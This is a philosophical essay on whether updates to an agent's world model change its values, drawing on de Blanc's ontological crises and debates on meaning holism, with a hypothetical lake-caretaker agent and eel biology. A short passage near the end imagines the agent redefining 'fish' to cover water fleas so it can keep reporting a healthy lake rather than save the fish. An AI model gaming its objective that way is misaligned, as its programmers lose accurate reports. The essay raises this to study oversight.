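# Whether small changes in a world model shift an agent's values, when concepts depend on the whole theory

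## Values stated in the terms of a world model

An agent that plans ahead relies on a world model, the theory it uses to predict and explain what it observes, including the entities it takes to exist. It also relies on a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world model a number for how good that state is. The utility function is therefore stated in the model's terms. One that rewards healthy fish, for example, only works if the model includes fish, and an agent that revises its beliefs about fish may unintentionally end up pursuing a slightly different goal. How likely this is depends on what gives the agent's concepts their content. If, as some philosophers hold, each concept gets its content from the whole theory around it, a minor correction to one part of the model might alter what the agent values everywhere else.

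De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the standard example of a model change that upsets an agent's values. An agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to state in terms of atoms, because in the agent's model their movement determines temperature. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clear-cut objects and may not appear at all, so the old utility function no longer has anything to apply to. Goals that look more exact have the same problem. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI safety web portal Arbital, describes an imaginary machine that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Its inventors chose diamond because the definition seems precise (carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms), but the definition's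 precision depends on how precisely the model defines a carbon atom.

De Blanc's proposed repair is a translation, a map from the states of the new world model to those of the old one. Write O₀ for the set of old states and O₁ for the set of new ones. The utility function is U: O₀ → ℝ and the translation is φ: O₁ → O₀. The composite U∘φ then scores the new states: take a new state, find the old state that φ assigns to it, and read off that state's score. The map need not settle on a single old state. It may give a probability to each, in which case the new score is the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities:

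(U∘φ)(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) · U(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

Everything now hangs on the choice of φ, which de Blanc made by matching the predictions of the two models as closely as possible.

The change from classical to quantum physics is about as large as a change of model gets. The changes discussed below are much smaller, and an agent that learns will make them all the time. For example, Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes a program that analyses gene sequences, reads about new discoveries in genetics and updates its knowledge of genes. Its makers want it to keep doing the same job throughout. In a case like this, nearly every new state has an obvious old counterpart, so the translation looks trivial.

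### A caretaker and its eels

Suppose an agent looks after a lake. Its utility function counts the healthy fish in the lake, and its world model includes the belief that eels breed in the mud on the bottom. Aristotle similarly concluded that eels come out of the earth, a belief that lasted for centuries according to EMBRC, a European marine research body. The agent then revises only its belief about how eels breed. It now thinks that eels leave fresh water when they mature and breed in the Atlantic, and that their young drift back and swim up the rivers.

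The evidence that European eels breed in the Sargasso Sea is good but indirect. In the early twentieth century, the Danish biologist Johannes Schmidt found the smallest eel larvae concentrated there. Wright, Piper and colleagues (2022), in *First direct evidence of adult European eels migrating to their breeding place*, fitted satellite tags to 26 eels in the Azores. Five tags surfaced in the Sargasso Sea, and one eel had reached the presumed breeding area. At that point, nobody had collected eggs or spawning adults there.

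In the old model, a state of the lake is a pair (r, e), where r is the number of healthy fish of other kinds and e is the number of healthy eels, and the agent's utility is U = r + e. The new model adds a third number, a, for eels that grew up in the lake and are now at sea. One translation leaves out the absent eels and maps (r, e, a) to (r, e). Another includes them in the lake's population and maps (r, e, a) to (r, e + a). For a lake with 300 other fish, 40 eels and 10 more eels in the Atlantic, the first translation gives a score of 340 and the second gives 350. A translation that assigns probability one half to each reading gives 345.

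The old utility function favours neither translation, although the words "in the lake" may seem to support the lower figure. In the old model, the fish in the lake and the fish that grew up in the lake were the same animals, so the programmers could have used either phrase. The two translations agree wherever a is zero, and the old model had no other kind of state. The programmers may well have an opinion about eels at sea, but they never had a reason to write it down.

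### Where a concept gets its content

How much else the eel revision changes also depends on what gave "fish" and "eel" their meaning. Philosophers have defended three kinds of answer.

Atomism is the view that each word or concept has its meaning independently of its relations to others. On one causal version, "cat" means what it does because a chain of use leads back to the animals that prompted people to say "that's a cat", whatever a speaker now believes about cats. A caretaker whose concepts work like this can learn anything about eels without changing what it means by "fish".

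Molecularism holds that a word's meaning depends on only a small part of a theory, which many different theories can share. *Holism* (Block, 1998) gives the example of "chase", which a molecularist might define as "try to catch". On this view, a revision to the world model affects a value only if it changes one of the few beliefs that define the value's terms.

According to holism, the meanings of all the words in a theory or language depend on one another, so changing one changes the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of "squirrel", which has inferential links to "animal", which is linked to "koala", which is linked to "Australia". In the same way, a belief about how eels breed affects the meaning of "eel", which affects the meaning of "fish", which affects what the caretaker is trying to protect.

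### What makes an update small

The eel revision looks like a small update, but there are at least three ways to measure it and they need not agree.

The agent has changed one belief, but this count is rough. Changing one belief also changes others, such as whether the mud contains eel eggs or whether a lake cut off from the sea can keep up its stock of eels, and it is not obvious what counts as a single belief.

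A change in a world model can also be measured by the evidence needed to produce it. An observation that is twice as probable on the ocean theory as on the mud theory carries one bit of evidence for the ocean theory and doubles its odds. An agent that gave the ocean theory a probability of 0.45 needs one bit to reach 0.62, which may be enough for it to start planning with the new model. An agent that gave the same theory a probability of one in a thousand needs about ten bits just to reach even odds.

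One can also compare what the two models predict. De Blanc used KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in bits: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose the caretaker keeps a trap at the lake's outlet. On the old mud theory, young eels should come up from downstream on one spring night in a hundred, and on the new ocean theory, on one night in two. With the ocean theory's predictions as P and the mud theory's as Q, the divergence is about 2.3 bits a night, so a few nights of trapping should be nearly enough to tell which theory is right. With P and Q exchanged, it is about 0.9 bits, since KL divergence is not symmetric.

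An agent that traps eels might also change its mind about where in the Atlantic they breed. In *No new evidence for an Atlantic eels spawning area outside the Sargasso Sea*, Hanel, Marohn and Westerberg (2022) responded to a proposal that eels spawn along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge instead. An agent that switches between these views has changed a belief outright, and may have needed a great deal of evidence to do so. Yet it still expects the same catch in its trap, so the divergence between its old and new predictions is practically zero. For a team tracking eels by satellite, as Wright and colleagues did, the same switch would change the predictions considerably. A divergence therefore means little unless we specify what the agent can observe.

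### What an update might change

A small update, by whichever measure, could affect an agent at four levels: the content of a concept, its reference, the ranking of outcomes, and the action the agent chooses. A concept's reference is whatever it picks out in the world. Content is harder to define. Reiland (2023), in *Meaning change*, distinguishes it from reference using "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to Venus but differ in content. Brigandt (2006), in *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts*, uses "content" more broadly, to cover a concept's reference, its inferential role and the epistemic goal that scientists pursue with it. For the caretaker, the useful sense is inferential role, which is what the agent is prepared to infer from the claim that something is an eel, or a fish.

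Changing the eels' destination in the world model from the Sargasso Sea to the Mid-Atlantic Ridge changes only content in this sense. The agent draws a different conclusion about where a departing eel is headed, but its concept still picks out the same animals, it still prefers more healthy fish to fewer, and it acts the same way on the lake.

Switching from the mud theory to the ocean theory can also change what the agent does. Suppose it can put a screen across the lake's outlet. On the mud theory, the screen keeps eels from straying, and the agent expects 300 other fish and 50 eels with it, compared with 300 and 45 without it. On the ocean theory, the screen shuts out the young eels coming up from the sea. The old ones die off, and after some decades the agent expects 300 fish with the screen and 350 without it, so it takes the screen down. The agent still ranks outcomes by the number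 of healthy fish in the lake, although someone watching might conclude that its values had changed.

A concept's reference can change without changing how the agent ranks outcomes. "Fish" can mean any aquatic animal, and The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* finds traces of this use in words such as "starfish" and "crayfish". If reading about how eels breed leads the caretaker to sort animals by anatomy and descent instead of habitat, its concept of fish no longer includes whales or crayfish. If the lake has neither, every outcome the agent can bring about keeps its old score. If the lake has 200 crayfish, the same lake scores 200 lower.

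Suppose, finally, that the programmers cared about native stock and worded the goal as healthy fish of kinds that breed in the lake. Compare a lake holding 50 eels and 300 other fish with one holding 320 other fish and no eels. While the agent believes the mud theory, it counts the eels and scores the lakes 350 and 320. Once it believes the ocean theory, it scores them 300 and 320 and prefers the lake without eels. The reference of "kinds that breed in the lake" has not changed, because it never included eels and the agent was wrong to count them. The agent's ranking reverses if outcomes are described by the animals in the water, but not if they are described by the number of lake-breeding fish, since the agent prefers more of those under both theories.

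It can be hard to tell a corrected error from a changed concept in real cases too. In 1818 Judd, a New York oil merchant, went on trial for buying whale oil without the inspection that a statute required for "fish oils". A leading naturalist testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is, but the jury found against Judd. Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, argues that "fish" had a common usage that included whales and a zoological one that did not, and that the dispute was over which one applied in the statute. Reiland argues that medieval whale-fishers already used "fish" for a natural kind and mistakenly thought whales belonged to it. On this view, people's conception of fish has changed since then, but the word's meaning and what it refers to have not. An artificial agent that stops counting whales as fish has taken up a different concept if Phillips's account is the right model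 for it, and has corrected a mistake about the same concept if Reiland's is. Its behaviour can't show which has happened, because it stops counting whales as fish either way.

### Learning a fact and changing the model

So far this report has treated the eel revision as a change of model, but one could as easily describe it as learning a fact. De Blanc distinguished an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in within a model. When the caretaker counts its eels and finds 40 where it expected 50, it learns which state the lake is in. Its utility function already has a score for that state, so nothing needs to be translated. *What's a good ontology?* (2015), by contrast, describes a change of model as adding a node to a network of concepts or removing one. By that description, a caretaker that acquires the concept of a lake eel at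 sea has changed its model.

How to classify the eel revision depends on how the programmers built the old model. If they gave it a variable for the breeding place of eels, with "lake" and "sea" as possible values, the agent has only learned the variable's value, and its utility function covered both possibilities from the start. If they built births in the mud into the rules by which one state of the lake leads to the next, the agent needs new rules, new states and a translation between the old states and the new. The English sentence "eels breed at sea" describes what the agent learned equally well in both cases. De Blanc raised the possibility of dropping the distinction and giving the agent one large model with utilities for only some of its states, leaving it to generalise to the rest. This seems to move the difficulty more than remove it, since the agent would still need a utility for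 eels at sea, which nobody had supplied.

A holist has a deeper reason to distrust the line. Learning a fact within a model means changing a belief while the model's terms keep their meanings, which is impossible if meaning depends on all of a speaker's beliefs, as some holists hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this is hard to believe, since most people find it obvious that someone who comes to believe there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo still means the same thing by "elephant". To agree with them, a holist would have to separate the beliefs about elephants that fix the word's meaning from those that merely use the word. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no principled way to do this. Block supports this with an example from physics teaching, where students learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, along with methods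 for solving problems, because the terms can't be defined in more familiar ones. Block attributes to Quine and Donald Davidson the view that there is no clear difference between a change of meaning and a change of belief.

Block also points out that there can be clear cases on both sides even without a principled line between them. Nobody can say how many hairs separate a bald man from one who is not, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, counting eels may clearly change only beliefs, and replacing classical physics may clearly change meanings, even if learning where eels breed is a borderline case. A holist who rejects this argument and lets every belief contribute to every meaning arrives at the instability thesis, which holds that any change of belief changes the meanings of the terms involved. On this view, the caretaker changes what it means by "eel" even when it only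 counts its eels.

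## The argument that any change of belief changes what is valued

The instability thesis is about meaning, and it takes a few more steps to reach values. The full argument has four premises:

1. An agent specifies its values with concepts from its world model.
2. Each concept gets its content from its place in the whole model.
3. Any change in the model therefore changes the content of every concept.
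4. A change in the content of a valued concept is a change in what the agent values.

It follows that the caretaker changes what it values when it learns where eels breed, and also when it only counts its eels. Premise 3 is stronger than the instability thesis, which covers only the terms in the belief that changed. Extending the change to every concept requires the added assumption that some chain of connections links each concept to all the others. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, call the stronger claim the "total change thesis", a name they take from the philosopher Peter Pagin.

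Let B be everything the agent believes, m(B) the content that those beliefs give to "fish", and v(m(B)) what the agent values when its utility function counts fish. Premise 2 is that m(B) depends on all of B. Premise 3 is stronger, because it requires that m never give the same content for two different sets of beliefs. Premise 4 requires that v never give the same values for two different contents. The argument could fail at premise 3 or 4, because if either function sometimes gives the same output for different inputs, some changes of belief may leave the agent's values unchanged.

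Premise 1 is the least controversial of the four. An agent could avoid it by valuing observations directly, such as the readings of a fish counter. An agent that kept an unchanged copy of its old utility function would still need a translation to score the states of a new model. The doubt about whether "fish" has kept its content would then become a doubt about whether the translation is right.

### From confirmation to meaning

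The best-known argument for premise 2 comes from how people test theories. Quine (1951) considered the verification theory of meaning in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. On this theory, a statement's meaning is the method of confirming or disconfirming it, so two statements mean the same if the same experiences would count for and against them. The theory extends to single words, since two words are synonymous if swapping one for the other never changes a statement's meaning. If each statement about eels had its own list of confirming experiences, "eel" could keep its meaning while the rest of the model changed.

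Quine argued that statements have no such lists. Locke and Hume had tried to trace each idea back to sense experience, and in 1928 Rudolf Carnap set out to translate whole statements about the physical world into a language of sense experience, logic and set theory. Carnap planned to assign qualities such as colours to points in space and time so as to produce the least eventful world that fitted our experience. Whether a particular point is red then depends on which assignment works best overall, so "red is at this point" has no translation of its own into statements about experience. Quine concluded that statements about the external world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body".

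In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh illustrates the idea with two cases from astronomy. Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the orbits that astronomers had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers kept the law for Uranus, looked for another planet and found Neptune, but they eventually gave up the law over Mercury. They could not work out by logic alone which assumption was wrong in either case. The caretaker is in the same position if its trap stays empty all spring, since the ocean theory may be wrong or the trap may have a hole in it.

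Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, combines the two parts: if meaning is a matter of confirmation, and only whole theories can be confirmed, then meaning belongs to whole theories. One can resist this conclusion by rejecting either part. Someone who thinks "eel" gets its meaning from eels, not from the tests for eels, can accept everything Quine wrote about testing and still reject premise 2.

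Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, rejects the claim about confirmation. A visitor who sees two peaches in a bowl has good reason to believe they are peaches, without inferring it from anything else. But a visitor who knows that the host works for a company that makes wax fruit should hesitate, so background knowledge seems to matter. Cornwell answers that adults can start from a more cautious belief, that there appear to be peaches, and then check it against what else they know. This may make some beliefs independent of the rest, but probably not the ones the caretaker needs. Its utility function counts fish, and on Cornwell's account, concluding that an apparent fish is a real one still draws on other beliefs.

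Quine later called his early statement of holism "needlessly strong" and wrote instead of "chunks" of science, meaning clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh argues that only Quine's emphasis changed. Either way, the size of the unit matters for premise 3. One cluster might contain the ocean theory, the belief that the trap works and the belief that it is spring, but nothing about the caretaker's boat. A revision about eels would then affect the concept of a boat only if other clusters overlapped enough to pass the change on.

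Other philosophers reach premise 2 without the verification theory. According to inferential-role semantics, a word's meaning consists in the inferences people make with it. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block 1993) defends this view and gives the example of someone who infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake". If every inference counts towards meaning, this one is part of the meanings of "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", and a person who doesn't make it means something different by all three words. The argument that every inference counts is that some of a word's inferences must belong to its meaning, and that if some do, they all do. Atomists deny that any do, while molecularists accept that some do but deny that all of them therefore must.

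### What atomists and molecularists have to explain

If atomists or molecularists are right, premise 2 is false, but both have difficulties of their own.

A causal atomist may trace a word's meaning back to the things that first prompted people to use it. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a well-known counterexample, the name "Madagascar". It originally referred to part of the African mainland, and it now refers to the island because of a misunderstanding, even though the chain of use leads back to the mainland. A first use also doesn't settle the meaning by itself, because whoever first pointed at an eel and named it was also pointing at a fish and an animal. Choosing between these meanings requires some beliefs about what sort of thing the speaker was naming. If those beliefs help to fix the meaning, the theory is no longer purely atomist.

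Other atomists look at what causes people to apply a word now. Suppose the caretaker mistakes water snakes for eels on dark nights. Water snakes are then among the causes of its eel reports, and the atomist has to explain why "eel" doesn't just mean "eel or water snake". Some philosophers have proposed counting only reports made in good conditions, or only those made while learning the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such proposal has convincingly kept errors out of word meanings. This is a practical problem for a utility function, because a caretaker whose concept covers water snakes makes no mistake when it counts them.

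Causal theories also have trouble with words like "big" and "unless", which don't refer to a kind of thing you could point to. They may have the same trouble with "healthy" in the caretaker's utility function, if it is more like "big" than like "eel".

Molecularists need to say which inferences make up a word's meaning. The traditional answer is the analytic ones, which hold because of what the words mean rather than how the world is. Quine's attack made many philosophers doubt that any inferences are analytic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they have become more hopeful about analyticity in recent decades, though it is still controversial. Block raises a separate objection, that there are too few analytic truths to determine what words mean. It may be analytic that cats are grown-up kittens and that dogs are grown-up puppies, but one can't use these truths to tell "cat" from "dog"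 without already knowing what "kitten" and "puppy" mean.

People who design artificial systems may have an easier time, since they can declare which statements define a term. In *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, Barton, Fabry and Ethier study formal ontologies, which are structured vocabularies that define classes of things and the relations between them. They argue that holism is less pervasive there than philosophers of language have traditionally assumed, and even less so if a term's meaning consists only of necessary conditions. The caretaker's programmers could similarly declare that a fish must have gills and that its breeding place is irrelevant. But an agent that learns its world model from data doesn't start with such declarations, so somebody would have to decide which of its beliefs define its terms.

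### Dependence without instability

Even if atomism and molecularism both fail, premise 3 doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that their failure supports only the weaker claim that the facts that determine one word's meaning are connected with the facts that determine other words' meanings. A change in those facts must change the meanings only if different facts always produce different meanings.

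Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, compares this with course grades. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but a different score on one quiz usually leaves the grade the same. Suppose an exam counts for 80 percent of the mark and ten quizzes count for 2 percent each, with an A for 90 or above. If a student with 93 had scored five marks out of ten lower on one quiz, they would have 92, which is still an A. For a student with 90.4, losing the same five marks would lower the grade from an A to a B. So the grade depends on the quiz in the sense that the quiz decides it for some students. Premise 3 would require the quiz to decide the grade for every student.

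Jackman calls holism radical if it treats the function from beliefs to meanings as one-to-one, so that different beliefs always give different meanings. Holism is moderate if it treats the function as many-to-one, so that different beliefs sometimes give the same meanings. The function from quiz scores to letter grades, for example, has to be many-to-one, because ten quizzes marked from 0 to 10 have about 26 billion possible sets of scores and there are only a handful of grades. Only radical holism leads to the instability thesis.

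Whether meanings are more like letter grades or the full list of scores depends on what meanings are. Suppose that "mug" refers to whatever objects make most of a speaker's beliefs about mugs true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give the case of someone who stops believing their favourite mug is in the kitchen and starts believing it is in the study. All the speaker's beliefs help to determine what "mug" refers to, but it is hard to see why this change should make the word refer to different objects.

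Jackman concedes that theories that identify meaning with inferential role usually remain one-to-one, unless their defenders can separate the inferences that make up a meaning from the rest. If the meaning of "eel" is the set of beliefs and inferences that go with the word, changing any of them changes the meaning. More generally, Jackman expects meanings to be unstable when a theory locates them inside the speaker, and more stable when things outside the speaker help determine them.

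This concession makes the four-premise argument harder to defend. The main reasons for believing premise 2 are the verification theory and inferential-role semantics, and both tie meaning to use so closely that premise 3 usually follows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes point out, someone who weakens that tie to avoid premise 3 gives up those reasons for premise 2, and so needs another argument for holism. Moderate holists have one, since they think we can't interpret any part of what a person believes without looking at the rest. But their kind of holism doesn't support the conclusion about values.

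Block describes David Lewis's suggestion for loosening an inferential-role theory without abandoning it. If three inferences are closely linked to a word, one can define the word as whatever fits at least two of them. The caretaker might associate "eel" with being long and slippery, breeding in the mud and turning up in the trap. Eels don't breed in the mud, but they fit the other two descriptions, so the caretaker was thinking about eels all along. Block notes that this approach increases the risk that more than one thing will fit. Lampreys, for example, are also long and slippery and may turn up in the trap.

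*Holismo semântico moderado* (2026), an article in the Brazilian journal *Veritas*, sides with Jackman in defending moderate holism and emphasises that some beliefs matter more than others in determining what a word means. For an agent, this would mean that the number of beliefs an update changes is a poor guide to whether the update threatens a valued concept.

### Several meanings for each concept

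In 1996, the philosopher Eric Lormand proposed a way to accept even the most extreme holism, by treating a concept as having many meanings at once, one for each rough test a person uses to apply it. In Lormand's example, a child named Larry has three tests for birds: whether something is a feathered flying animal, whether mommy calls it "a bird", and whether it is similar enough to birds Larry has already seen. Larry's brother Moe has only the second test. The brothers still share the meaning that comes from that test, so they can agree or disagree about whether Tweetie is a bird in that sense. Likewise, a person who gives up one test keeps the meanings that come from the others.

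This approach looks promising for the caretaker, which could have one test for eels that mentions mud and another that checks for similarity to labelled photographs from its programmers. When it adopts the ocean theory, it drops the first test and keeps the second, and its utility function can go on using the meaning the second test provides.

*Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence 1998) replies that the tests consist of concepts too, which are no more stable than the concept of a bird. Suppose Larry learns something new about feathers. This changes the test "feathered flying animal", and with it his concept of a bird. Larry believes that birds are animals, so his concept of an animal changes, then his concept of a human, and then his concept of mommy. That changes the test "thing that mommy calls a bird", which was supposed to stay the same. Larry may also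 believe that mommy's hair is similar to his own. If so, his concept of similarity changes, and the third test changes too. So a single new belief changes every meaning the concept has.

They also doubt that sharing a meaning is enough to share a concept. If Larry thinks that birds croak and that Susie is afraid of them, and Moe thinks the same about frogs, then Larry's concept of a bird may have more in common with Moe's concept of a frog than with Moe's concept of a bird.

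Lormand mentions that some basic concepts might have meanings that don't depend on any others, and that one could add a concept's reference to its list of meanings. Margolis and Laurence accept that this would provide some stability, but only to the extent that it made the theory less holistic. This seems right. So the labelled photographs can keep the caretaker's values stable only if something outside the web of beliefs determines what counts as similar to them.

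Their chain from feathers to mommy is convincing only against radical holism, the version Lormand had adopted for the sake of argument. Under moderate holism, any link may fail to pass the change on. The chain has six steps from the concept of a feather to the test about what mommy calls things. If each step independently passed on a change half the time, only one change in 64 would get through. A real network of concepts has many routes between any two points, so the true figure could be much higher, but a change still isn't guaranteed to spread everywhere.

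### Whether values follow content or reference

If the content of a concept is the set of beliefs and inferences that go with it, premise 3 is true but is little more than the claim that a change of belief is a change of belief. The argument then depends mainly on premise 4, which needs to be supported by a reason to think that what an agent values depends on content in this fine-grained sense.

Two-factor theories suggest that a change of belief need not change what is valued. They divide meaning into an internal role, often called narrow content, and reference, often called wide content. Block illustrates the internal role with twins who grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whiskey. At ten, the twins are exactly alike inside, so the word has the same internal role for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it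 is whiskey, so the internal roles now differ. Ordinary learning must have changed at least one of them. But the reference has stayed the same for each twin. If the first twin's father asked him at ten to keep the grug cold, he should still be cooling the beer at twelve.

A two-factor theorist can therefore accept premises 2 and 3 for internal roles and reject premise 4. When the caretaker adopts the ocean theory, its inferences about eels change, but its utility function is still about the same animals.

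The internal role still matters for what the agent does. Nineteenth-century naturalists took the eel's transparent larva for a separate kind of fish. An agent that valued eels and shared this belief might destroy eel larvae, although they are eels. Predicting the agent's behaviour requires knowing how it thinks about eels, but whether it is achieving its goal depends on what "eel" refers to.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, two of holism's main critics, asked what holds the two factors, internal role and reference, together, and why a word couldn't have the same internal role as "water" but refer to the number four. An agent with such a concept would reason sensibly about rain and rivers while its utility function was about a number. If internal role determines reference, as many followers of Gottlob Frege would expect, this mismatch is impossible. But then a change in the role might change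 the reference, and premise 4 regains some of its force. If the role doesn't help to determine reference, changes of belief don't change reference, but it is mysterious why an agent that thinks about fish should have a utility function about fish.

Jackman's distinction allows a middle option, in which a word's internal role determines its reference but different roles can determine the same reference. Reference would then survive most changes of role, though not all. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that present-day defenders of two factors are more likely to adopt something like David Chalmers's two-dimensional framework. In this framework, a word has a "primary intension", roughly a rule for what the word picks out depending on how the world turns out to be. For "eel", the rule might be to pick out the kind of animal that most of the trapped ones belong to, wherever that kind turns out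 to breed. The caretaker could apply the same rule before and after it learned about the Sargasso Sea. A person's inferences may help explain why a word has a particular rule, but the rule is distinct from those inferences, so this is no longer holism about meaning itself.

### When an old plan fails

If the conclusion of the four-premise argument held for every change of belief, however, an agent could never learn that an old plan had failed to serve a goal it still has. When the caretaker adopts the ocean theory and takes down the screen it had put up to keep its eels from straying, most people would say it has discovered that its plan didn't serve its goal. But if "fish" changed its content in between, the caretaker had one goal when it put the screen up and another when it took it down. Its judgement that the screen is bad for fish is about the new goal. It can't make the same judgement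 about the old one, because it no longer has the beliefs that gave the old concept its content.

The classic objection that holism makes changing one's mind impossible has the same structure. In Block's example, someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. Rejecting it changes which inferences the person makes, so on a radical holist view the sentence now means something else, and there is no single claim that the person has stopped believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that drawing a new conclusion raises the same problem. Accepting the conclusion adds a belief, which changes what the words in the premises mean, so an apparently valid inference turns out to be invalid. Since planning consists of such inferences, the caretaker's goal would change between considering the screen and deciding to remove it.

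Some holists respond to the objection about belief by accepting that, strictly speaking, nobody ever changes their mind, and explaining why people seem to. The corresponding response about values, that every change of belief changes them, is harder to accept. An agent whose goal was to look after the fish in its lake, and who wanted to keep that goal, would have a reason not to count the fish, even though counting them is part of looking after them. Its programmers would learn nothing from being told that its values had changed, because that would be true after every update.

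Programmers who accepted this argument would also lose a distinction they need, between changing what a word means and changing a belief about the facts. Quine held that one can keep any statement true by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that this is trivial if changes of meaning are allowed, since one could go on saying that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Verhaegh quotes a 1962 letter in which Quine accepted that the thesis was probably trivial, and explained that the division between meaning and fact was part of what he was questioning. The division matters for an agent with a goal. A caretaker whose fish were dying could keep believing that its lake was full of healthy fish by letting "fish" cover water fleas. Its programmers would want to be able to say that it had changed the meaning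 of "fish" instead of saving the fish.

Holists have tried to restore the distinction in several ways. Akeel Bilgrami argues that only some of a person's beliefs matter in a given context. Two people discussing whether to put sugar in coffee need to share the belief that sugar is sweet, but not their views about where it comes from. Similarly, how eels breed is irrelevant when the caretaker decides how much to feed its fish, so "fish" could keep the same local meaning there. Breeding does matter when the caretaker decides about the screen. Bilgrami can still exclude the disputed belief from the local meaning, so that the agent would be thinking about the same thing before and after the update. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the resulting meanings are less useful for explaining behaviour, since people act on the beliefs they disagree about.

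Another option is to let a whole community determine what a word means. If the caretaker uses "eel" to mean what zoologists mean by it, the agent can change its own beliefs without changing the meaning. But zoologists also keep learning, so the problem returns. Robert Brandom instead ties meaning to the inferences that people should make, whether or not they make them. European eels already bred at sea before the caretaker found out, so the correct inferences about where they breed stayed the same. This handles corrected mistakes well, but it does less for facts that really change, such as the price of eels, unless one excludes those facts from the meaning.

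The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in October 2026, concludes that no single reply seems free of problems but that a combination may succeed. It also leaves open the argument that atomism and molecularism are no better off than holism. It includes, among the theories that lead to holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on which other words occur around it, which people mostly associate with large language models. Grindrod and colleagues defend this kind of holism by arguing that a change can affect every word and still leave most meanings very similar. If that is right, the programmers can ask how much an update has changed the caretaker's values instead of whether it has changed them at all. They would then need a measure of similarity, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that a holist can provide one. The obvious way to compare two people's concepts is to count the beliefs they share,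 and radical holism implies that they share none.

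## Gradual drift and sudden switches of reference

An update to an agent's world model can change what the agent values in two ways. If the content of its concepts can vary by degrees, a small update changes that content slightly, and a series of updates makes it drift. If each concept instead refers to one of several separate things in the world, most updates don't change what it refers to, but an occasional small update switches its reference to something else.

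The caretaker's goal of healthy fish in the lake could change gradually or suddenly. The lake has no sharp edge where its inlet stream enters, so what the agent counts as "in the lake" can creep upstream metre by metre. The meaning of "fish" would instead switch suddenly if the word can only mean either animals with gills or animals living in the lake. Nobody has a use for the groupings one could invent in between, such as the gilled animals plus one particular water snake. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, likewise excludes gerrymandered groupings from the things a scientific term might refer to.

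### Why a changing reference has to jump

Suppose the caretaker revises its model smoothly, so that its confidence in one belief falls continuously from 1 to 0. Let t measure how far the revision has gone, from 0 to 1, and let R(t) be what "fish" refers to at that point. If R(t) is always one of a few separate candidates, it either stays the same throughout or jumps from one candidate to another.

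This holds because a continuous map from a connected space (one that is all in one piece, like the interval from 0 to 1) to a set of separate points is constant. If R is continuous, it stays as near to R(t) as one likes close enough to t. Since the candidates are separate, staying near enough to one means staying on it, so every t has a short stretch around it on which R doesn't change. If R did change somewhere, its first constant stretch would end at some point. But R is also constant on a short stretch around that point, so the first stretch can't end there. A continuous R therefore never changes, and a reference that does change must jump.

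Programmers can't avoid a switch by making the agent learn in smaller steps. If "fish" means gilled animals before a revision and lake animals after it, then even if they divide the revision into a thousand steps, the meaning will change completely from one candidate to another in at least one of them. Smaller steps do help with drift. If a concept's content is a position on a continuous scale and varies continuously with t, a fine enough division makes the change at each step as small as one likes, although these changes may still add up to a large one.

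None of this shows that a reference will ever change, and the theorem gives no help in finding the point where it does.

### Similar contents instead of identical ones

Many holists accept that contents change all the time but reply that they usually change very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman held that what our words mean depends on everything we believe. In 1973 he proposed replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, and Block proposed the same in 1986. On this view, someone who accepts a sentence about Bernini and later rejects it has rejected something very similar to what they accepted.

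Block compares this to replacing belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. A person can be 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent claims, yet only about 37 percent sure that all of them are true. If we can only say "believes" or "disbelieves", this person believes every claim but disbelieves the combination, which looks like a contradiction. Using degrees of belief removes the apparent contradiction. However, Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are supposed to be similar, or how those dimensions relate.

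A radical holist can't measure similarity by counting shared beliefs. Suppose the caretaker has 40 beliefs about eels and revises only the one about breeding. It still accepts the other 39 sentences, but for a radical holist none of them expresses the same belief as before. "Eels are fish", for example, now expresses a different belief because the meaning of "fish" has changed too. Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity of belief presupposes some identical contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even the number of shared sentences can be low, since someone who has never been to Omaha may accept very few of the sentences about it that a person who grew up there accepts.

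Jackman's answer is to identify beliefs by the conditions under which they are true, which depend on what their terms refer to. As long as "eel" and "fish" still refer to the same animals, the caretaker's old and new beliefs that eels are fish have the same truth conditions and can legitimately be counted as shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that two-factor theorists can use the same method. Unlike them, Jackman lets the whole set of beliefs determine reference.

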